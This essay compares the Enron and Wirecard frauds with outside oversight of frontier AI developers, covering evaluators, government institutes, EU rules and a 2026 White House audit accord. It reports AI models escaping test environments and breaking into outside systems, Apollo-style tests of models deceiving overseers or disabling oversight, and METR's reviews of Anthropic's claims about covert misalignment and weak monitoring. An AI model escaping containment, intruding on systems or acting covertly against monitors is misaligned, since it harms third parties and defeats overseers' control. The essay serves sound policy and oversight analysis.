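# Do the Enron and Wirecard failures hold lessons for the external oversight of AI developers?

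## What was hidden at Enron and Wirecard, and who failed to see it?

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001, and Wirecard, a German payments company, became insolvent in June 2020. For years, executives at both companies had reported profits that the businesses had not earned, while large accounting firms approved the accounts and public authorities let the companies keep operating. People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) now cite the two collapses as warnings about frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and about the outsiders who test those models or check the developers' safety claims. How far the warnings apply depends partly on what happened at Enron and Wirecard, and on what each outsider there had agreed to check.

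External oversight means checks on a company by people it does not employ. For a publicly traded company, the most familiar check is the financial audit. Management prepares the accounts, and an outside accounting firm tests them against evidence such as contracts, invoices and letters from banks. The firm then gives an opinion on whether the accounts are free of material misstatement, meaning errors large enough to sway an investor. If it concludes without reservations that they are, it gives an unqualified, or "clean", opinion.

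Auditors check samples rather than every transaction, so a clean opinion gives only reasonable assurance, which international auditing standards define as a high but not absolute level of confidence. The standards also state that auditors are more likely to miss fraud than honest error, because fraudsters forge documents and coordinate their stories. A clean opinion on false accounts therefore doesn't by itself prove that the audit was bad.

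A supervisor is a public body that must watch a company or market and can act on what it finds, for instance by demanding documents or imposing fines. An auditor has no such powers, though it can refuse to sign off on a company's accounts. "Watchdog" is a broader term for any outside party that others expect to notice and report trouble, including journalists and investors as well as supervisors and auditors.

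### Enron

Enron began in the 1980s as a gas pipeline company in Houston, Texas. By 2000, under its chairman Kenneth Lay and his deputy Jeffrey Skilling, it traded gas, electricity and much else, and reported revenue of about $100 billion. Its accounts relied heavily on two techniques, neither illegal in itself.

One of Enron's methods was mark-to-market accounting, which values a contract at what it is worth today and books any change in that value immediately as profit or loss. This works well for things with a daily market price. Enron also applied it to long contracts that nobody traded, and valued them using its own forecasts. In 2000 it signed a twenty-year deal with the video rental chain Blockbuster to deliver films over the internet, and booked more than $110 million of profit on it. The two companies abandoned the deal within a year.

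The other technique was the off-balance-sheet partnership, a legally separate entity whose debts and losses stay out of the parent company's accounts. American rules at the time let a company leave such an entity out if an independent investor controlled it, had put in at least 3 per cent of its capital and stood to lose that money.

To see how the two fit together, suppose a company signs a ten-year contract to supply gas and expects to take in $100 million and spend $70 million.

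1. Under ordinary accounting it would report the $30 million profit as it delivered the gas, about $3 million a year. Under mark-to-market it reports the whole $30 million in the first year (ignoring the discount for having to wait). No cash need have come in yet.
2. In the second year costs rise, and the forecast profit drops to $10 million. The company now has to report a loss of $20 million.
3. Before it does, it sets up a partnership and hands it $20 million of its own shares. An outside investor adds about $600,000, just enough to pass the 3 per cent test. The partnership promises to make good any fall in the value of the contract.
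4. The company reports a $20 million loss on the contract and a $20 million gain on the partnership's promise. The two cancel out.

Only the $600,000 and the company's own shares back the promise, so nobody outside has really taken on the risk. If the share price halves, about half of the loss falls on the company again.

Enron's versions were much larger and more complicated. Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer, ran two partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2, that did business with Enron, so he had an interest on both sides of the deals. Enron and LJM2 set up four entities called the Raptors, which were backed largely with Enron stock and which Enron used to offset losses on its investments in other companies. The most detailed early account is the Powers report of February 2002, written by a special committee of Enron's board led by the law professor William Powers. The committee found that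 the Raptors had inflated reported earnings by almost $1 billion in little more than a year, and that Fastow had made at least $30 million from the partnerships. In the first Raptor, LJM2 put in $30 million and got $41 million back before the hedging began, so by then it had none of its own money at risk. The committee's account calls for some caution because it was investigating its own company and could not compel testimony. The later criminal cases, however, supported its main findings.

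Some of this was at least partly public. Enron's footnotes mentioned deals with partnerships that a senior officer managed, but in wording too vague for most readers to follow. The directors knew more. In October 2000 a committee of directors reviewed a chart showing $27 billion of Enron's $60 billion in assets off the balance sheet, according to the July 2002 report on the board by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Other facts were secret. Chewco, a partnership from 1997, passed the 3 per cent test on paper, but Enron had supplied $6.6 million in cash as security for money that was supposed to come from outsiders. Andersen's chief executive told Congress in December 2001 that Enron had kept this arrangement from the auditors.

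The structure failed when Enron's share price fell, because the Raptors could no longer cover the losses. On 16 October 2001 Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million, and at about the same time it disclosed a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity. On 8 November it restated its accounts back to 1997, which removed nearly $600 million of past profit and brought hidden debt back onto the balance sheet. Chewco was one of the main reasons for the restatement. At the end of the month the rating agencies cut Enron's debt to junk, and a rival, Dynegy, pulled out of a rescue merger. Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December, listing $63 billion in assets, which made it the largest bankruptcy in American history up to then.

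Three watchdogs matter most in what followed:

- Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the accounts. It also earned large fees from Enron for other work.
- The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal supervisor of American securities markets, was there to enforce the rules on what listed companies must disclose, partly by reviewing their filings. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs reported in October 2002 that the agency had reviewed no Enron annual report later than the one for 1997.
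- The board of directors was there to oversee the executives on behalf of shareholders. Most of its members were not Enron employees, but a board is part of the company, so it counts as external oversight only in a loose sense. Enron's board had set aside the company's code of conduct so that Fastow could run the LJM partnerships.

Fastow pleaded guilty in 2004, testified against his superiors and was sentenced to six years in prison. A jury convicted Lay and Skilling of fraud and conspiracy in May 2006. Lay died that July, before sentencing, and a judge vacated his conviction, as is usual when a defendant dies before an appeal. Skilling was sentenced to just over 24 years, reduced to 14 after a partly successful appeal, and left custody in 2019. Investors recovered about $7.2 billion in settlements, mostly from banks that had helped finance Enron's deals.

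In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice because its staff had shredded Enron documents as the SEC began to investigate. The charge did not concern the quality of its audits. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, ruling that the trial judge had misdirected the jury, but by then the firm had given up its licences and lost nearly all of its 85,000 staff worldwide.

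### Wirecard

Wirecard's fraud was simpler than Enron's. The company, based in a suburb of Munich, processed card payments for online shops. It collected the money from the customer's bank, took a commission and passed on the rest. In September 2018 it joined the DAX, the index of Germany's thirty largest listed companies. Its market value peaked that year at €24 billion.

Much of Wirecard's growth supposedly came from Asia. Wirecard said that in countries where it had no licence, partner firms handled payments for it and owed it a share of the commission. Three partners, in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines, accounted for most of this "third-party business". According to Wirecard, the commissions went into accounts that a trustee held on its behalf, rather than into its own accounts, as security in case merchants failed and customers needed refunds. Wirecard reported the trustee's balances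 as cash. The evidence for both the sales and the cash consisted largely of documents from the partners and the trustee. By the end of 2019 the supposed balance was €1.9 billion, about a quarter of Wirecard's reported assets.

Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) had been questioning Wirecard's business for years. In October 2019 Wirecard hired the accounting firm KPMG to clear its name. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not confirm that the third-party revenue from 2016 to 2018 existed. Wirecard's regular auditor, EY, was then auditing the 2019 accounts and asked the two banks in the Philippines that were supposed to hold the money to confirm that they had it. The banks replied that the documents were false.

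On 18 June 2020 Wirecard announced that EY could not confirm the €1.9 billion. Markus Braun, the chief executive, resigned the next day. The company soon conceded that the money probably did not exist, and three days later it filed for insolvency (Compliance Week, *EY Germany receives two-year ban over Wirecard audit work*). Half of the reported revenue and most of the profits were also fictitious. In 2022 a Munich court declared the accounts for 2017 and 2018 void.

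Here too there were three watchdogs:

- EY, one of today's four largest accounting firms, audited the accounts. It gave clean opinions for close to a decade, and for several years it failed to get crucial account information from a Singapore bank where Wirecard claimed to hold large sums, according to the Irish Times' *German watchdog finds EY's Wirecard audits grossly negligent* (2024).
- The Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP) was a private body, recognised by the state, that examined the published accounts of listed companies, some by sampling and some on suspicion. It depended on the companies' cooperation and could not force anyone to hand over documents.
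- BaFin, the federal supervisor of banks and financial markets, stood behind FREP with the public powers that the panel lacked. It could ask for an examination, and take one over if a company refused to cooperate or if it seriously doubted the panel's result. BaFin also supervised Wirecard's banking subsidiary, but treated the parent as a technology company.

Two official inquiries examined how these bodies had performed. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the European Union's market supervisors, published a peer review in November 2020. It found deficiencies at FREP and at BaFin, which had moved against Wirecard's critics in 2019. A committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, reported in June 2021. Unlike ESMA, the committee could summon witnesses and obtain government files, and its report is the fuller record of what the authorities knew. The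 committee's parties disagreed about how much blame the finance ministry deserved.

The criminal case has moved far more slowly than Enron's. Braun has been in custody since July 2020 and on trial in Munich since December 2022 with two other former managers, one of whom, Oliver Bellenhaus, is the prosecution's chief witness. A fourth man, the former board member Jan Marsalek, disappeared in 2020. Knauth's *Wirecard-Skandal* (2026) explains that everyone at the trial accepts there was fraud on a scale of billions and that they disagree only about who committed it. Braun's defence is that the Asian business was real and that Marsalek and others diverted the proceeds without his knowledge. In September 2026 the presiding judge, Markus Födisch, rejected this as speculation, saying the court had found no sign that the third-party business existed or that anyone had embezzled its profits. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's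 *Wirecard-Prozess* adds that Födisch warned Braun he could forfeit almost €39 million if convicted.

That was a strong hint, but the court had not yet given its verdict. As of early December 2026, the prosecutors had not said what sentences they wanted, and the court planned to give judgment on 14 January 2027, according to Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026). By then the trial will have had more than 300 days of hearings.

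Germany's audit regulator, the Auditor Oversight Body (Apas, 2023), found breaches of professional duty in EY's audits of Wirecard for 2016 to 2018. It fined the firm €500,000 and five auditors between €23,000 and €300,000 each. It also barred EY for two years from taking on new audits of "public-interest entities", which include listed companies and banks, but let it keep existing clients. Seven more auditors handed in their licences, which ended the proceedings against them without a ruling.

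EY dropped its appeal in March 2024, and the ban was due to expire in 2026. People with knowledge of the Apas findings told the press that the regulator had judged the audits negligent, in some cases grossly so, but had not established criminal intent. Intent matters because without it, German law caps the firm's civil liability at €4 million. Munich prosecutors were not bound by the regulator's view, and the Irish Times reported in April 2024 that they were still investigating current and former EY partners.

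Civil claims are also unfinished. American investors dropped their suit in November 2025 because there was no money to recover, according to Bloomberg Law's *Wirecard Investors Drop Fraud Case as Recovery Money Fizzles Out* (2025). A month later Germany's highest civil court largely sided with Wirecard's insolvency administrator and ordered EY to disclose its audit files for the last four financial years before the collapse, as Beaver reported in *EY Must Release Wirecard Audit Files, Top German Court Says* (2025). In October 2026 the same court refused to let shareholders bring EY into a collective test case about false information to investors, because Wirecard's management, not EY, had published the accounts. Knauth notes that shareholders can still sue EY separately for breach of its duties as auditor.

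## Who checks AI developers from outside, and who compares them to financial auditors?

No outside firm yet audits a frontier AI developer's safety every year, under published standards and with a signed opinion, as Andersen audited Enron's accounts. Private organisations test some models by agreement with the developers, a few governments run institutes that do much the same, and the European Union has rules that come close to requiring outside tests. In the United States, six companies have promised to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026.

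### Evaluators, institutes and the European rules

An AI evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or reviews its safety claims, often with access the public doesn't have. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, is best known for estimating the length of the tasks a model can complete on its own. Apollo Research, founded in London, looks for signs that a model would deceive the people in charge of it, for example by giving it a goal and a chance to switch off oversight that stands in the way. Other evaluators specialise in hacking or biology.

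The developer typically lets the evaluator use a new model for a short period before release. The model stays on the developer's computers, and the evaluator sends it prompts and receives answers through an application programming interface (API). The developer then summarises the findings in a system card, the document it publishes with the model to describe the tests and known risks. Some evaluators also publish their own reports.

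How much an evaluator learns depends on what the developer agrees to provide. Before OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it showed METR some of the model's written-out reasoning and answered questions about its training. METR disclosed that it needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications staff before publishing its report.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments use only public information and products. When developers give assessors more access, they usually negotiate a separate contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Several of the paper's nearly fifty co-authors work for evaluators, including METR and Apollo, so they are well placed to know about these contracts, but their employers also stand to gain if auditing grows.

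Evaluators also need to protect their test prompts. When they test a model through an API, the developer receives the prompts in readable form and could train a later model on them. Developers could avoid this by giving evaluators the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but they almost never do. In August 2026 AVERI, a non-profit institute led by Miles Brundage, tested Google's Gemini on prompts that Google could not see. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the method, which combined redacted code with hardware attestation, in which a chip provides cryptographic evidence of the software it is running. AVERI still had to trust Google at some points in the process.

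Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, employs technical staff who test leading models, often before release. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Both work mainly through voluntary agreements, so they are more like government evaluators than supervisors with legal powers, such as the SEC or BaFin. IFP, a Washington think tank, has urged Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials directly.

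In June 2026 an executive order asked developers to give the US government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The order expressly does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". But *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the order laid the groundwork for a mandatory system because it provides for a government benchmark to measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

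The European Union goes further. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate these models, unless the model is no riskier than one that has already passed or a proper search finds nobody qualified. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. The European Commission's AI Office can request information and evaluate models itself, and the Commission can fine developers. Of the bodies that now check AI developers, the AI Office is the most like a financial supervisor.

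### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a short document with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI. The White House calls it the Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new term for AI. It followed a run of security incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed that their models had reached beyond test environments (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

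The companies promised "four layers of controls and audits", each of which closely resembles part of how a listed company checks its accounts. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text.

| What the six companies promised | Nearest counterpart in financial reporting |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they do what their developers intend) and keep them from hacking | Internal controls over payments and bookkeeping |
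| An internal team that checks the controls and makes sure someone fixes any problems | Internal audit |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | External auditor |
| An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them | Audit committee |

So the comparison with financial auditing has substance, whether or not the drafters had it in mind. Enron had a counterpart to every item in the right-hand column.

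Under the accord, the external auditor assesses whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". This is narrower than a financial audit, which also gives an opinion on the accounts themselves. The equivalent here would be an opinion on whether the model is safe enough. A developer could pass the accord's test with controls that work perfectly but guard against the wrong danger.

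The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December with the administration's AI task force. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who ran the SEC from 2017 to 2020. According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, by 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they will "aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance. "Monitor model safety" could cover more than checking controls, so the scope of the auditors' work may depend on their contracts.

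The nonbinding agreement still lacks some force, although Semafor, which broke the news of the deadlines, wrote that the meeting "adds heft" to it (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and each company hires its own. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Several of the promised practices were already in place at the six companies, as Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*.

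Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that he was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the accord's steps into law over time. Some AI statutes and bills already provide for audits.

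### Who invokes Enron and Wirecard?

People who write about AI oversight draw quite different lessons from the two frauds. Amy Winecoff, a fellow at the Center for Democracy & Technology in Washington, sees Enron mainly as a failure of company culture. She writes that Enron prized risk-taking, punished employees who raised concerns and listed "integrity" among its values without acting on it. In *What Today's AI Companies Can Learn from the Fall of Enron*, Winecoff (2024) advises AI companies to put their principles into practice, protect internal critics, give risk teams real authority and hire people who disagree with one another.

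She also says Andersen's auditors were too close to Enron's staff to examine the accounts objectively. The two groups celebrated birthdays in the office and went on holiday together. She warns that because AI audits have no common professional standards, a company could hire a firm for "audit washing", which looks like scrutiny but misses serious problems.

The cultural lesson is hard to test, since many aggressive, risk-loving companies never commit fraud. It is also addressed to executives, and Enron's executives were the ones deceiving people. A shortage of standards may well be a problem for AI audits, but Enron isn't good evidence for it, because Andersen had detailed standards to follow and still approved the accounts.

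In *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023), Markus Anderljung, of the research organisation GovAI, and colleagues treat failures of external scrutiny in other industries as a warning that having outside checkers is not enough. They list six things that scrutiny needs: access, a searching attitude, proportionality to the risk, independence, resources and expertise. The list helps explain particular failures. Andersen, Enron's auditor, had plenty of resources and expertise, and better access than any journalist. It most plausibly lacked independence and a searching attitude, so a reform that only gave auditors more access would not have fixed the main weakness in Enron's oversight.

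David Hartmann and colleagues mention Wirecard in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, a 2024 paper on how the European Union could build a system of AI audits. They argue that the AI Act gives researchers and civil society too little access to data and models, and that any effective system must include audits by such outsiders. The Wirecard case fits their argument because the company's appointed auditor gave clean opinions for years while people with no contract with the company raised doubts.

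Brundage and colleagues treat financial auditing as both a model and a warning. They use the model to answer the objection that developers can't let strangers see their secrets. Companies already show sensitive records to financial auditors under controlled terms, and the auditors publish conclusions that others can rely on. The recommended safeguards reflect the warning: auditors would disclose their financial ties, developers could not shop around for a favourable auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between the two sides. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent exploration of other ways to pay auditors. They propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron. And they would grade audits by assurance level, so that readers know how much confidence each one supports.

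Like a set of accounts, a system card is a company's description of itself, which an outsider can check against evidence. But developers have no equivalent of the detailed rules on what a set of accounts must contain. Two competent evaluators may also disagree about whether a test result is reassuring, whereas two competent accountants will normally agree on how much cash a company has in the bank.

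These writers have different priorities for oversight. Winecoff would improve the company, Hartmann and colleagues would give access to researchers and civil society, and Brundage and colleagues would build up a profession of auditors. The frauds alone can't show which of them is right, because anyone can find some resemblance between Enron and an AI developer, and some resemblances matter much more than others.

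### When does a lesson carry over?

Philosophers of science have worked on this problem because scientists often reason by analogy. In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), Mary Hesse distinguished two kinds of relation. Horizontal relations are likenesses between two cases, such as an echo being like a reflection, or pitch being like colour. Vertical relations hold within a single case and are usually causal, such as the motion of waves producing an echo. On her view, an analogy supports a prediction only if the features that the two cases share take part in the vertical relations.

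Hesse also sorted the features of an analogy into positive (known likenesses), negative (known differences) and neutral (not yet known either way). If someone compares an AI evaluator with Andersen, one positive feature is that both rely on the company for access. One negative feature is that Andersen had accounting rules to apply, while the evaluator has nothing equivalent. People most want to know whether evaluators soften their findings to keep their access, and that feature is neutral until someone investigates.

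Paul Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010) turns similar ideas into two requirements. First, the person making the argument must state how the shared features are connected with the result in the original case, which Bartha calls the prior association. Second, there must be reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, with no known difference that removes something essential to it. An argument the philosopher Thomas Reid made in 1785 falls short of this standard. He reasoned that other planets might well have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they circle the sun, receive its light and in some cases turn on an axis. These likenesses are real, but life also needs things such as liquid water and a suitable atmosphere, and Reid had no evidence that the planets had them.

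Another difficulty is that people study Enron and Wirecard because they failed. Many companies with honest accounts also paid Andersen and EY to audit them, so finding the same feature in both frauds doesn't show that it caused them. Showing that would require evidence from many more companies, or a detailed record of how the feature affected particular decisions.

Taken together, these points give a test for any supposed lesson:

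1. Name the mechanism, which means explaining how one thing led to another in the original case.
2. List the conditions that the mechanism needed.
3. Check whether each condition holds in AI. If they all do, the lesson transfers.
4. Ask separately whether the remedy fits, because a remedy has conditions of its own.

Wirecard shows that auditors should get evidence from its source, not through the company they are auditing. EY found that €1.9 billion was missing when it asked the banks directly instead of relying on documents from Wirecard's partners and trustee. Until then, people with a reason to deceive EY could shape what it saw. The deception required a claim about a fact that someone could misstate, and evidence that passed through the company or its associates.

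The second condition plainly holds in AI. An evaluator working through an API can't see which model is answering, and usually has to take the developer's word that the public will get the same one. In April 2025 Meta submitted a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes. Meta had tuned this version for conversation, and it differed from the one the company released. Meta had labelled the entry experimental, and the ranking had nothing to do with safety, so the case isn't comparable to Wirecard. But it shows that the tested and released models can differ without any forgery, and without most readers noticing.

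The first condition holds only for some claims. Which version an evaluator tested and whether a promised safeguard is switched on are matters of fact. But even the developer may not know whether a model will still behave well in situations that nobody has tried. The lesson therefore applies to factual claims like the first two, and much less to claims about how a model will behave in untried situations.

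This remedy is harder to apply to AI developers. EY could write to the banks because a bank keeps its own records and has its own reasons to keep them accurate. A developer's weights and logs usually sit on computers that the developer owns or rents, and no outsider keeps a matching record. Hardware attestation, which AVERI used with Gemini, might eventually give evaluators some of the independent evidence that auditors get from banks. It is still at the pilot stage, and the pilot partly relied on Google.

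## Is AI risk hidden by someone, or unknown to everyone?

Someone at Wirecard knew that the €1.9 billion didn't exist, because someone had to forge the bank documents. Outsiders needed a way to discover what a few people already knew. Many of the AI dangers that worry people are unknown even to insiders. A developer may test a model for weeks and still not know whether it could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, or how it would behave with nobody watching. If nobody is hiding anything, better ways of catching liars won't help much, and the two frauds may hold few lessons for overseeing AI developers.

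The main objection to the comparison is that AI risk may be unknown to everyone, whereas people at Enron and Wirecard hid the problems there. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows why this objection is strong. In it, Anthropic argues that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely in its models, which roughly means that they probably don't have harmful aims that run through all their behaviour and that everyone has missed. Anthropic lists among the limitations of this argument that models might be better at acting covertly than it believes, and that their abilities might change suddenly as they grow. Company accounts also contain many estimates, but they rarely include the chance that the company has misunderstood its own product.

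The objection is right about a large share of AI risk. But it overlooks that outsiders can be ignorant about a developer in different ways, and that Enron's failure was a different kind from Wirecard's.

### Five kinds of ignorance

People outside a company can be in the dark about a danger for at least five different reasons.

| Situation | Financial example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Known and hidden | EY received forged documents for money that Wirecard didn't have | OpenAI learned in 2023 that a hacker had read internal messages, and didn't tell the public |
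| Known and presented selectively | Enron described its finance chief's partnerships in footnotes too vague to follow | Anthropic sounded surer in public than in private about how little AI was speeding up its research |
| Deliberately not looked for | An executive avoids asking how a partnership makes its money | A developer skips a test because a bad result would delay a release |
| Unknown to all | What Enron's twenty-year film deal with Blockbuster would really earn | Whether a new model has abilities that no test has brought out |
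| Known but read differently | In late 2000 the short seller James Chanos bet against Enron after reading its published accounts, while most analysts recommended the shares | Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute disagree about why newer Claude models behaved better in tests |

At the 2006 trial of the Enron executives Lay and Skilling, the judge told jurors that if a defendant had deliberately avoided learning an obvious fact, they could treat him as having known it. Such avoidance is hard to prove, though, because a company that skips a test to avoid learning the result looks much like one that ran out of time.

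A dispute about OpenAI shows how hard it is to tell deliberate ignorance from an ordinary decision about time and money, since only the motive separates them. The company had said it would test specially trained versions of its models to see how much harm a determined person could do with them. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that it had done so only to a limited extent, and with older models. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said the public should know if the company wasn't following through. OpenAI replied that there was no agreed method for such tests, that it was confident in its own methods and that it described them in its reports. None of this explains why OpenAI ran so few of the tests.

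Some facts are unknown to everyone even though a company's files contain the evidence. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched roughly 141,000 transcripts in its own records and found three cases of Claude breaking into real outside systems during hacking tests, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). An evaluation partner had built the tests. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the tests to the open internet.

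The search missed some transcripts. Anthropic noticed this in August while assembling files to share with METR, and found a fourth break-in, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Nobody had lied about the January incident, but preparing for METR's review helped Anthropic uncover it before METR had read the file.

Anthropic's safeguards against chemical and biological misuse had a longer lapse. In August 2026, the company disclosed that it had overlooked an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a filter that screens a model's conversations for dangerous content. It therefore raised its earlier rating of that risk, though to no higher than "low", according to a security blogger's reading of the document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

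Other unknowns aren't recorded in any file. Searching old transcripts wouldn't settle whether a model has an ability it has never displayed, or what the next model will be able to do.

A danger that nobody knows about can also become one that someone hides. Until August, nobody at Anthropic seems to have known about the January break-in, so nobody could have concealed it. Once staff had found it, they could have kept quiet. As tests and record-keeping improve, developers will have more to hide, so the lessons about concealment from Enron and Wirecard could become more relevant.

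### Enron was harder to read than Wirecard

Detecting Wirecard's fraud required finding out whether two banks in the Philippines held the money the company said they did. An outsider could settle this with a reply from the banks, without understanding the payments business.

No single letter could have exposed Enron in that way. In "Open Secrets", a January 2007 New Yorker article, Malcolm Gladwell argued that Enron had disclosed much of what it was doing and that people had failed to make sense of it. He borrowed a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the national-security expert Gregory Treverton, in a passage that the blog Isegoria reproduces. Osama bin Laden's whereabouts were a puzzle, which one more piece of information could solve. What would happen in Iraq after the fall of Saddam Hussein was a mystery, because it called for judgment and there was, if anything, too much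 information.

Gladwell thought that prosecutors had treated Enron as a puzzle when it was a mystery. Enron had about 3,000 special-purpose entities, the legal vehicles behind its off-balance-sheet deals, and the paperwork for each probably ran to more than a thousand pages. Gladwell says in his article, which Talking Biz News quotes, that publishing all three million pages would hardly have helped investors.

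His best evidence is that some people did see the problem from public documents. In 1998, six Cornell business students studied Enron for a class project, found signs that it might be manipulating its earnings, and recommended selling the shares. The law professor Jonathan Macey had similarly argued in *A Pox on Both Your Houses* (2003) that disclosure protects investors only if analysts and other intermediaries are able and willing to interpret it. On this view, Enron's disclosures were poor, and intermediaries also did a poor job of interpreting them.

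AI evaluators, like Enron's investors, have to work out what a large, messy body of evidence means. Anthropic's August report is 186 pages long, and a reader can finish it without knowing how worried to be. Access to confidential information doesn't necessarily fix this. In the autumn of 2026, METR spent eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, with extensive access to unpublished data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR acknowledges that much of the confidential evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain how to put it together. More pages would not have solved the problem, much as Gladwell said of Enron.

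But Gladwell's defence of Enron goes too far. The New York Times columnist Joe Nocera called its central claim "hogwash". He also complained that people who thought the prosecutions had criminalised bad business decisions were already using Gladwell's article. The investment blog Crossing Wall Street reprints this complaint in *Questioning Malcolm Gladwell*.

The record on Enron's key partnerships supports Nocera. The Powers committee found that Enron had suggested, without adequate grounds, that its deals with Fastow's partnerships were on terms comparable to those it would have reached with unrelated parties. The public accounts did not disclose the cash that secured Chewco's supposedly independent money. At the 2006 trial, Fastow described a handwritten list, absent from the three million pages, of secret promises that his partnerships would not lose money on their deals with Enron.

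So Gladwell's explanation fits Enron's long-term forecasts much better than its partnerships. A careful reader of the published accounts could see that Enron's profits brought in suspiciously little cash, and could reasonably decide to sell the stock. But that reader could not have proved that the partnerships took on no real risk, because Enron had misrepresented the relevant facts. The forecasts were hard to judge, and that difficulty made Enron's lies about particular facts easier to miss.

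That combination is a more useful warning for AI than Wirecard's missing cash, because a false statement doesn't stand out when everyone accepts that its subject is complicated and uncertain.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outsiders and developers can also honestly disagree about the same evidence. The best-documented case is METR's review of the misalignment part of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". It argued that its models were unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that its tests and training made hidden harmful aims unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop most of the harm if Anthropic was wrong.

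Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as "relatively lightweight". They ran no tests of their own for the review and relied entirely on the internal version of the report, which contained material that Anthropic had left out of the public version. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions. After Anthropic commented, the reviewers changed some wording and clarified some points but kept all their conclusions.

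Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low as of July 2026. But they reached that view mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, and they put much less weight on alignment training or safeguards. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

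People can agree that a model's risk is low for different reasons, and those reasons determine how long the judgement will hold. If the risk is low because the model can't do much harm, the judgement becomes less reliable with each more capable model. If it is low because training has given the model good aims, or because monitors would catch harmful behaviour, the judgement might also hold for the next model.

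The confidential material also led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because the internal report included examples that the public version left out. Someone who read only the public version would have had too favourable a picture of one of the three things that Anthropic was relying on. The omission doesn't show an intention to mislead, since a company can have good reasons not to publish examples of how its monitors fail.

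A similar disagreement arose earlier. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but it based this conclusion partly on its own tests and judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. The report relied on a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". An auditor would recognise the miscount at once as an error of fact, but how much the survey was worth was a matter of judgment.

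By November, METR and Anthropic disagreed more about automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

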